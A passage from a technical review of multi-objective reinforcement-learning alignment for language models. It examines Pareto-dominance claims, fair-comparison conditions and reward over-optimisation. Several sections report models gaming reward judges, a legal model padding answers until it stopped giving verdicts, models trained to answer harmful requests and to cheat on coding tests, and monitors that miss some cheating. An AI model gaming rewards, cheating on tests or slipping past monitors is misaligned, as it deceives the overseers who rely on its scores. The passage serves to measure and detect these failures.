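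The paper also claims faster training. The gradient-based method reached its front about six steps, or roughly 9%, earlier than its baselines on average. However, its runs took 24 hours on eight H200 graphics processors, compared with 14 hours for hypervolume-guided runs, so it probably didn't save time. Hypervolume guidance took 2.5 fewer steps with GRPO, but 1.7 more with REINFORCE and 1.4 more with RLOO.

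Both methods worked less well with Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy fell whenever their answers became shorter. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the models' abilities before reinforcement learning. The result suggests that dynamic weighting helps most when a model still has room to improve on every reward, and that it can't remove a real conflict between rewards.

### When fixed weights are enough

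The theoretical argument for dynamic weighting is that a fixed weighted sum can miss part of the Pareto front, as it missed policy A in the worked comparison. If two policies score (1, 3) and (3, 1), no weighting selects a third policy at (1.8, 1.8), because it falls short of the straight line between them. A third policy at (2.2, 2.2), beyond the line, has the highest weighted sum when the first reward's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6.

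Mixing policies removes this limit here too. A developer can keep the two outer models and send each prompt to one of them at random, which gives an average of (2, 2). This requires extra storage and makes behaviour less predictable.

The drift penalty doesn't change this conclusion in the ideal case, where training can give every answer any probability. Let $V_i=J_i-\beta D_{KL}$ be the average reward minus the penalty. If we average the answer probabilities of two policies, each $J_i$ becomes the average of its two old values, and the divergence is at most the average of the two old divergences. Each $V_i$ is therefore at least the average of its two old values. This means the front of the $V_i$ can't curve inwards, so every policy on it maximises some weighted sum of them.

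Lu and colleagues argue that the relation between a language model's parameters and its rewards is too irregular for fixed weights to find the best trade-offs. An irregular relation can make training harder, but whether weighted sums miss a policy depends on the shape of the set of reachable value vectors, which the experiments don't measure. Dynamic weighting beat three fixed weightings, but a fourth might have done as well.

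Dynamic weights may not solve the problem for long. The paper's convergence result assumes that the weight-update rates, $\eta/\mu$, have a finite sum, so the weights eventually settle. From then on, training is close to ordinary training with fixed weights. The policy might pass through a part of the front that fixed weights would miss, and a checkpoint could capture it, but training wouldn't normally stay there. A useful test would be to retrain from the start with weights fixed at the dynamic method's final values. In the published run, the weight on conciseness quickly fell to about 0.2 while the weight on accuracy kept rising. If fixed weights like these did equally well, the gain would come from better weights rather than from changing them during training.

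### Three other claims of dominance

In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) train a single policy to follow weights written in the prompt, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. Their method, MO-ODPO, picks random weights for each training prompt and samples two answers. Reward models score both answers, the one with the higher weighted sum is treated as better, and a DPO update follows. They evaluate every method at eleven weightings, so each front has eleven points.

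Gupta and colleagues claim in their abstract that MO-ODPO dominates existing baselines, but in their results section they make an exception for ODPO Soups, which merges single-reward models as DPO soups does. ODPO Soups reached the highest score on each individual reward, so MO-ODPO can't have set dominance over it, although MO-ODPO may dominate many of the points in between. Gupta and colleagues do report that MO-ODPO's whole front dominates the other three baselines.

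They also used an AI judge, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, to compare the methods on individual prompts in a way that resembles Pareto dominance. On the dialogue task, the judge compared the methods' answers for helpfulness when the prompt favoured helpfulness, and for harmlessness when it favoured harmlessness. A method won a prompt only if it was better on one quality and at least tied on the other. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3% to 15% higher than the baselines'. This supports the ranking of the methods at two weightings, but it doesn't test the whole front.

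*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) describes MOPO, an earlier version of Agnihotri's method for improving one quality while keeping the others above thresholds. MOPO learns directly from pairs of answers and uses cautious estimates of the qualities it has to protect. Every few steps, it resets each threshold to a fraction of the current policy's result, so a quality can still fall below the starting model's level. With a fraction of 0.9, ten resets could let a quality fall to about 35% of its original value.

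The abstract says that MOPO's policies dominate the baselines. The paper's results for three rewards, with a model of 1.3 billion parameters, allow a direct check:

| Method | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness | MOPO compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 | – |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.20 | Incomparable |
| Hypervolume maximisation | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.11 | Dominates |
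| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 | Dominates |
| DPO on agreed pairs | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.05 | Dominates |
| Trained for helpfulness | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 | Incomparable |
| Trained for humour | −0.81 | 0.53 | −0.40 | Incomparable |
| Trained for harmlessness | −0.79 | −0.92 | 0.42 | Incomparable |

MOPO dominates three of the four multi-objective baselines. Rewards-in-Context, which puts target reward values in the prompt, scores slightly higher on harmlessness.

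The paper's plots of fronts for two rewards are harder to interpret. Agnihotri and colleagues sorted the test prompts into six clusters, and each point shows a policy's average rewards on one cluster. A user can choose a policy but not an easier prompt, so these points aren't alternatives in the usual sense. Suppose policy X scores (5, 5) on easy prompts and (1, 1) on equally common hard ones, while policy Y scores (4, 4) and (3, 3). X has the outermost point, but Y's average of (3.5, 3.5) dominates X's (3, 3). Comparing the policies within each cluster would avoid this problem.

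*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, which produces one policy per run. PAMA replaces negative advantages with zero, then chooses weights that bring the combined advantage as close to zero as possible. Because no advantage is negative by then, the combined advantage equals the smallest one. If this rule applies to each sampled action separately, advantages of (+2, +1) become 1 and advantages of (+3, −1) become 0. The policy would then learn only from actions that beat the baseline on every reward. This is similar to the filter in GD²PO, except that PAMA never penalizes actions that are worse than the baseline on every reward.

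He and Maghsudi compare PAMA's training curves with those of a fixed weighted sum and MGDA-UB, which combines the rewards' gradients. With GPT-2, PAMA finished higher than both on positive sentiment and length, averaged over eight runs. This supports the claim that PAMA's policy dominates those two policies, but it provides no evidence about other weightings because the paper doesn't compare Pareto fronts.

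PAMA is also mathematically guaranteed to converge to a Pareto stationary point, where, to a first approximation, no small change in the parameters improves every objective at once. A policy further away might still dominate it. The guarantee applies to the modified objectives, which ignore negative advantages, and it does not show whether PAMA's policies dominate another method's.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

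Methods should have the same training budget, preferably measured in computing time, since one training step can take much longer than another. Gupta and colleagues trained MO-ODPO for two passes through the data and each single-reward model for one, so the totals matched when there were two rewards. Lee, Cho and Park report computing time directly. Their method, MAESTRO, also trains one policy to follow weights in the prompt, but concentrates on the weightings it currently handles worst. It took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 18.5 to 20.4 for four other methods and 102 for eleven separately trained policies. The baselines had larger budgets, so the difference doesn't weaken a claim that MAESTRO has the better front.

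The sets should also contain similar numbers of policies, because adding policies can raise a set's hypervolume but never lower it. Suppose one method reports a single checkpoint and another reports eight, all equally good, with independent random errors on two rewards. The expected number of checkpoints on the Pareto front of all nine is $1+\tfrac12+\cdots+\tfrac19\approx2.83$, so the single checkpoint has a 31% chance of being on it. The other 69% of the time, at least one of the eight appears to dominate it by luck. Choosing the front on validation problems and measuring it again on new ones would remove much of this advantage.

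Rewards often rise as a policy moves further from the starting model, so a front may look better only because its policies have drifted further. Gupta and colleagues used the same penalty coefficient for their reinforcement-learning and DPO-based methods, but this doesn't ensure equal drift. Equal drift is even less likely when comparing MOPO with its DPO baselines, because MOPO regularly replaces its reference model with a recent version of the policy, while the baselines keep the original reference. A fairer comparison would measure how far every policy has moved from the starting model and compare policies at similar distances.

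Baselines need as much tuning as the new method. For policies that follow weights in the prompt, results depend heavily on the mix of weightings used in training. On the dialogue task, MO-ODPO trained with too many extreme weightings could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On the summarisation task, too many balanced weightings left its results clustered around one trade-off. Gupta and colleagues chose the best mix for each task, both for MO-ODPO and for the reinforcement learning baseline with weights in the prompt. Without that tuning, a sound method could have had a very poor Pareto front.

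Models trained with each method should answer the same prompts, and researchers should repeat training with several random seeds. Lu and colleagues ran REINFORCE three times in the constant-rate experiments because its convergence varied so much, but reported only the run that converged fastest. They did the same for the baselines, so this doesn't obviously favour either side, but it hides variation that readers need to see. Set dominance requires many comparisons to come out the same way, so a small error in one policy's score can overturn it. Reporting hypervolume for each seed, along with the share of policies in each set that the other set dominates by more than a chosen margin, would make the result easier to judge.

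Lee, Cho and Park used five seeds and four summary measures. MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of rewards, but they describe its Pareto front for humour and helpfulness as only comparable to that of Bone Soups, which merges separately trained models. They didn't include MO-ODPO, a method closely related to MAESTRO, as a baseline, so it remains unclear which of the two has the better front.

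## What gains on every reward model show about actual quality

The comparisons between training methods relied on the scores being accurate measures of quality. But a policy can also raise its scores by exploiting the reward models' mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking or over-optimisation. It may then dominate its baseline on every score and still be worse to use.

### A legal model that stopped answering

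Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. The reward ignored whether the answer was right. A program counted the citations, legal terms and words in each response and compared each count with the starting model's:

$$r=z_{cit}+0.7\,z_{term}+0.3\,z_{len},\qquad z=\frac{\text{count}-\text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}} .$$

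Each $z$ could range from −3 to 3. The prompt included an instruction to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". Training used GRPO with eight responses per question. The table compares the two models on 320 test questions.

| Measure | In the reward? | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations per response | Yes | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Legal terms per response | Yes | 0.094 | 1.075 |
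| Words per response | Yes | 107.1 | 193.4 |
| Responses with a yes or no in the required format | No | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Questions answered correctly | No | 50.0% | 7.2% |

The trained model dominates the starting model on the three rewarded measures. When correctness is added as a fourth measure, neither model dominates the other, and a user who wants the question answered would choose the starting model, even though it is only as accurate as guessing.

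Nearly all of the loss came from missing answers. The trained model gave a yes or no to about 35 questions and got 65.7% of those right, compared with 55.6% for the starting model. With so few answers, the 95% interval for the trained model runs from 49% to 79%. On a smaller test set, accuracy on answered questions fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, but the trained model answered only five. So the experiment doesn't show whether the model's legal reasoning changed.

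The length reward probably explains the missing answers. It increased with response length up to about 308 words, but generation stopped at 256 tokens, which is fewer than 308 words. Average response length grew from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half, and the limit cut off the ends of longer responses. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether the answers were cut off or the model learned to avoid giving a verdict. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would show which explanation is right.

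They also offer a proof that never giving a verdict is the best strategy under this reward. The proof assumes that a verdict doesn't affect the three counts, so a response earns the same reward with or without one. Leaving it out is then strictly better only when compared with short answers. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1, while responses averaged about 1.0 in the second half of training. A reward for correctness would need a weight of more than about 2 to make a short correct answer competitive.

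Between steps 15 and 45, the average reward rose by 0.26 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. The drift penalty was too weak to help, since it subtracted only about 0.00015 from the reward at step 45. Training on the dominance order would not have solved the problem either, because a long text full of citations dominates a short correct answer on these three scores.

The baseline was poorly measured. Sahoo and Shenk calculated the means from 24 responses, which averaged 0.25 citations, while the starting model averaged 0.056 on the test questions. A model that averaged 0.15 would therefore get a negative citation score despite beating the starting model. This hardly affects training, because GRPO subtracts the group average anyway, but it means the sign of a score doesn't reliably show whether a model improved.

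The experiment used one training run and scored outputs with simple programs, which are easier to exploit than a good AI judge. Its reward also left out correctness. The experiment shows how badly an unmeasured quality can suffer, but not how often that happens.

### When a higher score means higher quality

Let $Q_i$ be a policy's true average on quality $i$, and let $E_i$ be the reward model's average error. The measured score is $R_i=Q_i+E_i$, so the change from the baseline is

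$$\Delta Q_i=\Delta R_i-\Delta E_i .$$

A constant error cancels in the subtraction. The true quality improves only if the score rises by more than the error does. Here is a hypothetical example with two qualities:

| | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model: true quality + error = score | 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65 | 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60 |
| Trained model: true quality + error = score | 0.70 + 0.08 = 0.78 | 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 |
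| Change in score | +0.13 | +0.10 |
| Change in error | +0.03 | +0.15 |
| Change in true quality | +0.10 | −0.05 |

The trained model dominates the baseline on reward model scores, but its true honesty has fallen, so neither model dominates the other on actual quality. Testing on more prompts would not reveal this, because it reduces only sampling error. A developer who knew that the reward models' error could rise by at most 0.15 could require each score to rise by more than 0.15, and this model's gains would be too small on both qualities.

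Errors tend to rise because training favours responses with high scores, and a high score can come from high quality or from a generous mistake. Suppose that quality and error vary independently among a model's responses, with equal variances and normal distributions. A response that scores one point above average is then, on average, only half a point better. The other half is error. More generally, the expected gain in quality for each point of score is

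$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Cov}(Q,E)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q+E)} .$$

It becomes negative when the judge overrates bad responses so strongly that $\mathrm{Cov}(Q,E)$ is below $-\mathrm{Var}(Q)$. This requires the errors to vary more than the quality does. Early in training, the policy may have many real improvements to find, and the balance between quality and error can shift once it has made them. Sahoo and Shenk cite a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues in which true reward rose, peaked and then declined while the reward model's score kept increasing.

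For a quality $U$ that no reward model measures, the expected change in $U$ per point of score $R$ is $\mathrm{Cov}(U,R)/\mathrm{Var}(R)$, which can be positive, negative or zero. A developer can estimate this ratio before training by labelling some of the starting model's responses for $U$. In the legal experiment, correct responses had slightly lower values before training than incorrect ones on a separate score that mostly tracked length. This was a warning sign, but such correlations can change as training changes the policy.

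### What happened to qualities outside the reward

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) provide evidence from AI judges in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow a constitution with five rules. Three were to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two, to prefer certain cheeses and be pro-America, were arbitrary enough to be easy to track. The researchers then continued training with rewards that contradicted one of the rules.

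In one set of runs, the reward contradicted the rule against harm. A helpfulness judge rewarded the model for answering harmful requests, but only when they were written in a particular style. For other prompts, some runs used the helpfulness judge, some used a constitution judge, and others split the prompts between the two. Each response got a score from only one judge, so using both judges did not produce a two-component reward vector.

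With the helpfulness judge throughout, the share of restyled test requests that the character-trained models answered harmfully rose from at most 1.4% before this training to about 60% after 60 steps. Using the constitution judge for the other prompts slowed the increase, but the rate still averaged 65% after 120 steps. When the constitution judge scored only the prompts in ordinary wording, the rate after 60 steps ranged from about 25% to 65%, depending on the constitution.

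A control experiment better shows what happens to a neglected quality, because the runs behind these figures all rewarded the harmful behaviour directly. In the control, the researchers replaced the restyled harmful requests with harmless ones, so nothing rewarded harmful answers. The rate of harmful answers rose only to about the 8% that gpt-oss-20b had shown before any training. Harmlessness was still partly measured, however, because the reward discouraged harmful answers to requests in ordinary wording.

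Other qualities changed by different amounts. After the harmful-request training:

- The pro-America preference often weakened, even when the constitution judge supplied part of the reward, while the cheese preference mostly survived.
- Lying under pressure increased for gpt-oss-20b but barely changed for the character-trained models.
- All the models took harmful actions more often in simulated office tasks.
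- Accuracy at following instructions fell slightly.

An unmeasured quality is therefore at risk, but it doesn't always collapse. Earlier training can protect it, at least for a while.

Scoring a quality on one kind of prompt may also fail to protect it on another. In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained models on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. In some runs, about a quarter of the training text came from responses to conversational questions, including some about gaming a metric, and the constitution judge scored these responses. The models in these runs cheated on coding tests at least as often as models trained without the questions. An integrity score in a reward vector can miss cheating if the scored prompts never give the model a chance to cheat.

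Tan, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents*, found a sharper decline in a model that answers questions about images and videos. When they rewarded only the final answer, the model quickly became worse at marking the objects it mentioned in its reasoning. To counter this, they also rewarded that skill, and supported the approach with a theorem about combining many imperfect rewards.

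### The δ-Pareto theorem

The theorem uses a stricter kind of dominance. One answer δ-dominates another if it is better by at least $\delta$ on every true quality. An answer is δ-Pareto-optimal if no possible answer δ-dominates it. Tan and colleagues assume that reward model $i$ gives answer $a$ the score

$$r_i(a)=f\big(Q_i(a)\big)+\varepsilon_i(a),$$

where $f$ is an increasing function. The errors $\varepsilon_i(a)$ must be independent and have the same mean for every answer and reward model. Large errors must also be no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.

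Suppose the policy samples $n$ answers and a weighted sum of $m$ scores selects the best one. If each sampled answer has a probability $\beta$ of being δ-Pareto-optimal, the theorem claims that

$$P(\text{selected answer is δ-Pareto-optimal})\ \ge\ \big[1-(1-\beta)^n\big]\big[1-(n-1)e^{-Cm}\big].$$

The constant $C$ grows with $\delta$ and shrinks with $\sigma$, and it equals $\delta^2/(4\sigma^2)$ when the weights are equal and $f(Q)=Q$. The part of the argument about errors is sound, because if one answer leads by $\delta$ on every quality, its total lead grows in proportion to $m$, while the spread of the summed errors grows only in proportion to $\sqrt m$. With enough independent reward models, the better answer almost always gets the higher total.

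The number of rewards needed depends on the size of the errors. Suppose $\delta=\sigma$ and the policy samples eight answers. With three rewards, the number Tan and colleagues combine in their system, the second bracket is negative and the theorem gives no guarantee. Raising that bracket to 95% takes 20 rewards.

The claim about all possible answers fails even when the scores are perfect. Suppose three answers are possible, with true qualities (1, 0), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.8), and $\delta=0.1$. The policy gives each of the first two answers half the time and never gives the third. The answer at (1, 0) is δ-Pareto-optimal because no other answer is better on the first quality, but the answer at (0.5, 0.6) is not, because (0.7, 0.8) is better by 0.2 on both.

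An equally weighted sum ranks (0.5, 0.6), with a total of 1.1, above (1, 0), with a total of 1. With eight samples, the choice is therefore δ-Pareto-optimal only if all eight are (1, 0), which happens 0.4% of the time, compared with the theorem's stated minimum of 99.6%. The argument does establish that the selected answer is unlikely to be δ-dominated by another answer in the same group.

δ-Pareto optimality is also a low standard. The most detailed answer possible always meets it, even if that answer is false and harmful, because nothing can beat it on detail. As with ordinary dominance, more answers meet the standard as qualities are added, which is part of the reason the guarantee gets stronger with more rewards.

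### Judges that share a base model

Tan and colleagues say their reward models may be "noisy, biased and correlated with each other", but their formal assumption requires independent errors and allows correlation only between the true qualities. Independence is doubtful for AI judges built on the same base model, which are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

Suppose each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, of which a share $\rho$ comes from a mistake that all the judges make about the same answer. If the errors are normal and one answer is better by $\delta$ on every quality, the plain average of $m$ scores ranks the pair wrongly with probability

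$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2\left[\rho+(1-\rho)/m\right]}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging reduces only the part of the error that the judges don't share. The table shows the results for $\delta=\sigma$. In the last column the random errors are independent, but every judge also overrates the worse answer by $1.5\,\delta$, perhaps because it is longer.

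| Number of judges | Independent errors | Half the error variance shared | Shared bias towards the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% | 64% |
| 3 | 11% | 19% | 73% |
| 12 | 0.7% | 17% | 89% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 16% | 94% |

When half of the error variance is shared, any number of judges is at most as informative as two independent ones. A shared bias is worse. Adding judges averages out the random errors that sometimes offset it, so the wrong ranking becomes nearly certain. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the average error is the same for every answer. That assumption fails in the legal experiment if we read the three counts as measures of legal quality, because padding raises a response's score without improving the response.

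Tan and colleagues have some evidence that extra rewards help. In a small experiment, a model trained on all three rewards scored 0.4 to 2.0 points higher on seven of eight benchmarks than one trained on correctness alone, and 0.6 points lower on the eighth. But their reward also has a safeguard that the legal experiment lacked. A response earns no credit for its reasoning or for marking objects if its final answer falls short of a known correct one. The gains may therefore depend on this safeguard as much as on the number of rewards.

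### Whether agreement between judges reveals the problem

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation (2026)* trained a policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, to solve school mathematics problems from GSM8K, using the average score of four evaluators as the reward. One evaluator was the policy itself, and the others were fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Each evaluator's score was the log-probability it gave to "Yes" when asked about a solution.

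Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average score kept rising, so using evaluators from four model families did not prevent over-optimisation. Comparing the solutions with known answers revealed the decline, which the average score had hidden. All four evaluators assessed the same solutions for the same purpose, so this was not a test of separate qualities. A rising average also doesn't prove that every evaluator's score rose. Tracking the four scores separately would show whether the evaluators shared a weakness or the policy had mainly exploited one of them.

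The result fits earlier work on reward model ensembles. These ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues that *HARVE (2026)* cites.

Reading a few responses may not reveal the problem either. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking? (2026)* reports that AI judges without examples to guide them are easy to exploit when they grade mathematics. The responses that fooled them were ordinary wrong solutions with no strange text, so a reader would have to check the mathematics to notice the errors.

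A judge's weakness does harm only if the policy produces responses that exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found? (2026)* tries to predict which weaknesses a policy will learn to exploit during training. It measures hacking as the increase since the start of training, so a judge's initial errors don't count. Its main experiments started from policies that already produced some exploiting responses. In a run that started from a policy without this head start, only 5 of 76,800 sampled responses were exploiting ones, and the policy never learned to exploit the judge. Testing a judge on the starting model's responses can therefore miss a weakness that matters later.

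### Held-out judges and human checks

A held-out judge, which supplies no training reward, can reveal errors specific to the training judge but not errors that both share. In the earlier example, true honesty fell by 0.05 and the training judge's error rose by 0.15, so the training judge showed a gain of 0.10. Suppose 0.10 of the increase in error came from a weakness common to many judges. A held-out judge with that weakness would show a gain of 0.05, half the training judge's gain. The difference is a useful warning, but the held-out judge's result still has the wrong sign because honesty fell.

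In the SIPO experiments, outside reward models and the method's own filter gave conflicting results on how helpful the BeaverTails answers were. But when Khursheed and colleagues rescored their major results with other judge models, their main findings held.

A held-out judge should not rely on the same features as the reward. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score to flag responses that looked impressive without being correct. It used citations, legal terms and length, but in practice depended almost entirely on length. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so the score could no longer distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones.

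A check can also work better on one model than on another. Khursheed and colleagues had three Claude models look for cheating in the coding transcripts. On one of the two test sets, all three monitors caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheating than of gpt-oss-20b's. If two models both cheat on 30% of tasks and a monitor catches 90% of one's cheating but only 60% of the other's, the measured rates will be 27% and 18%, and the second model will look more honest even though both cheat equally often.

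Developers can use human ratings to estimate how much the judge's error differs between the baseline and the new model. Suppose a judge reports an honesty gain of 0.10 over several thousand prompts, and people rate both models' answers to 200 of these prompts on the same scale. On average, the judge's estimate of the gain exceeds theirs by 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimated true change is $0.10-0.15=-0.05$, with a 95% interval of about −0.12 to +0.02. Because the interval includes zero, the developer can't claim that honesty improved, but the ratings don't prove that it fell either. Narrowing the margin of error to 0.03 would take ratings on about 1,070 prompts, and each quality needs its own ratings.

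The ratings have to cover new prompts and responses from the trained model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle (2026)*, a judge's verdicts matched 80% of human labels on the 15 code directories used to tune its instructions, but 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. Length and confident language can also sway people, as the sycophancy in Williams's human preference data suggests. For questions with known answers, checking correctness directly is safer than asking people or models which response looks better.
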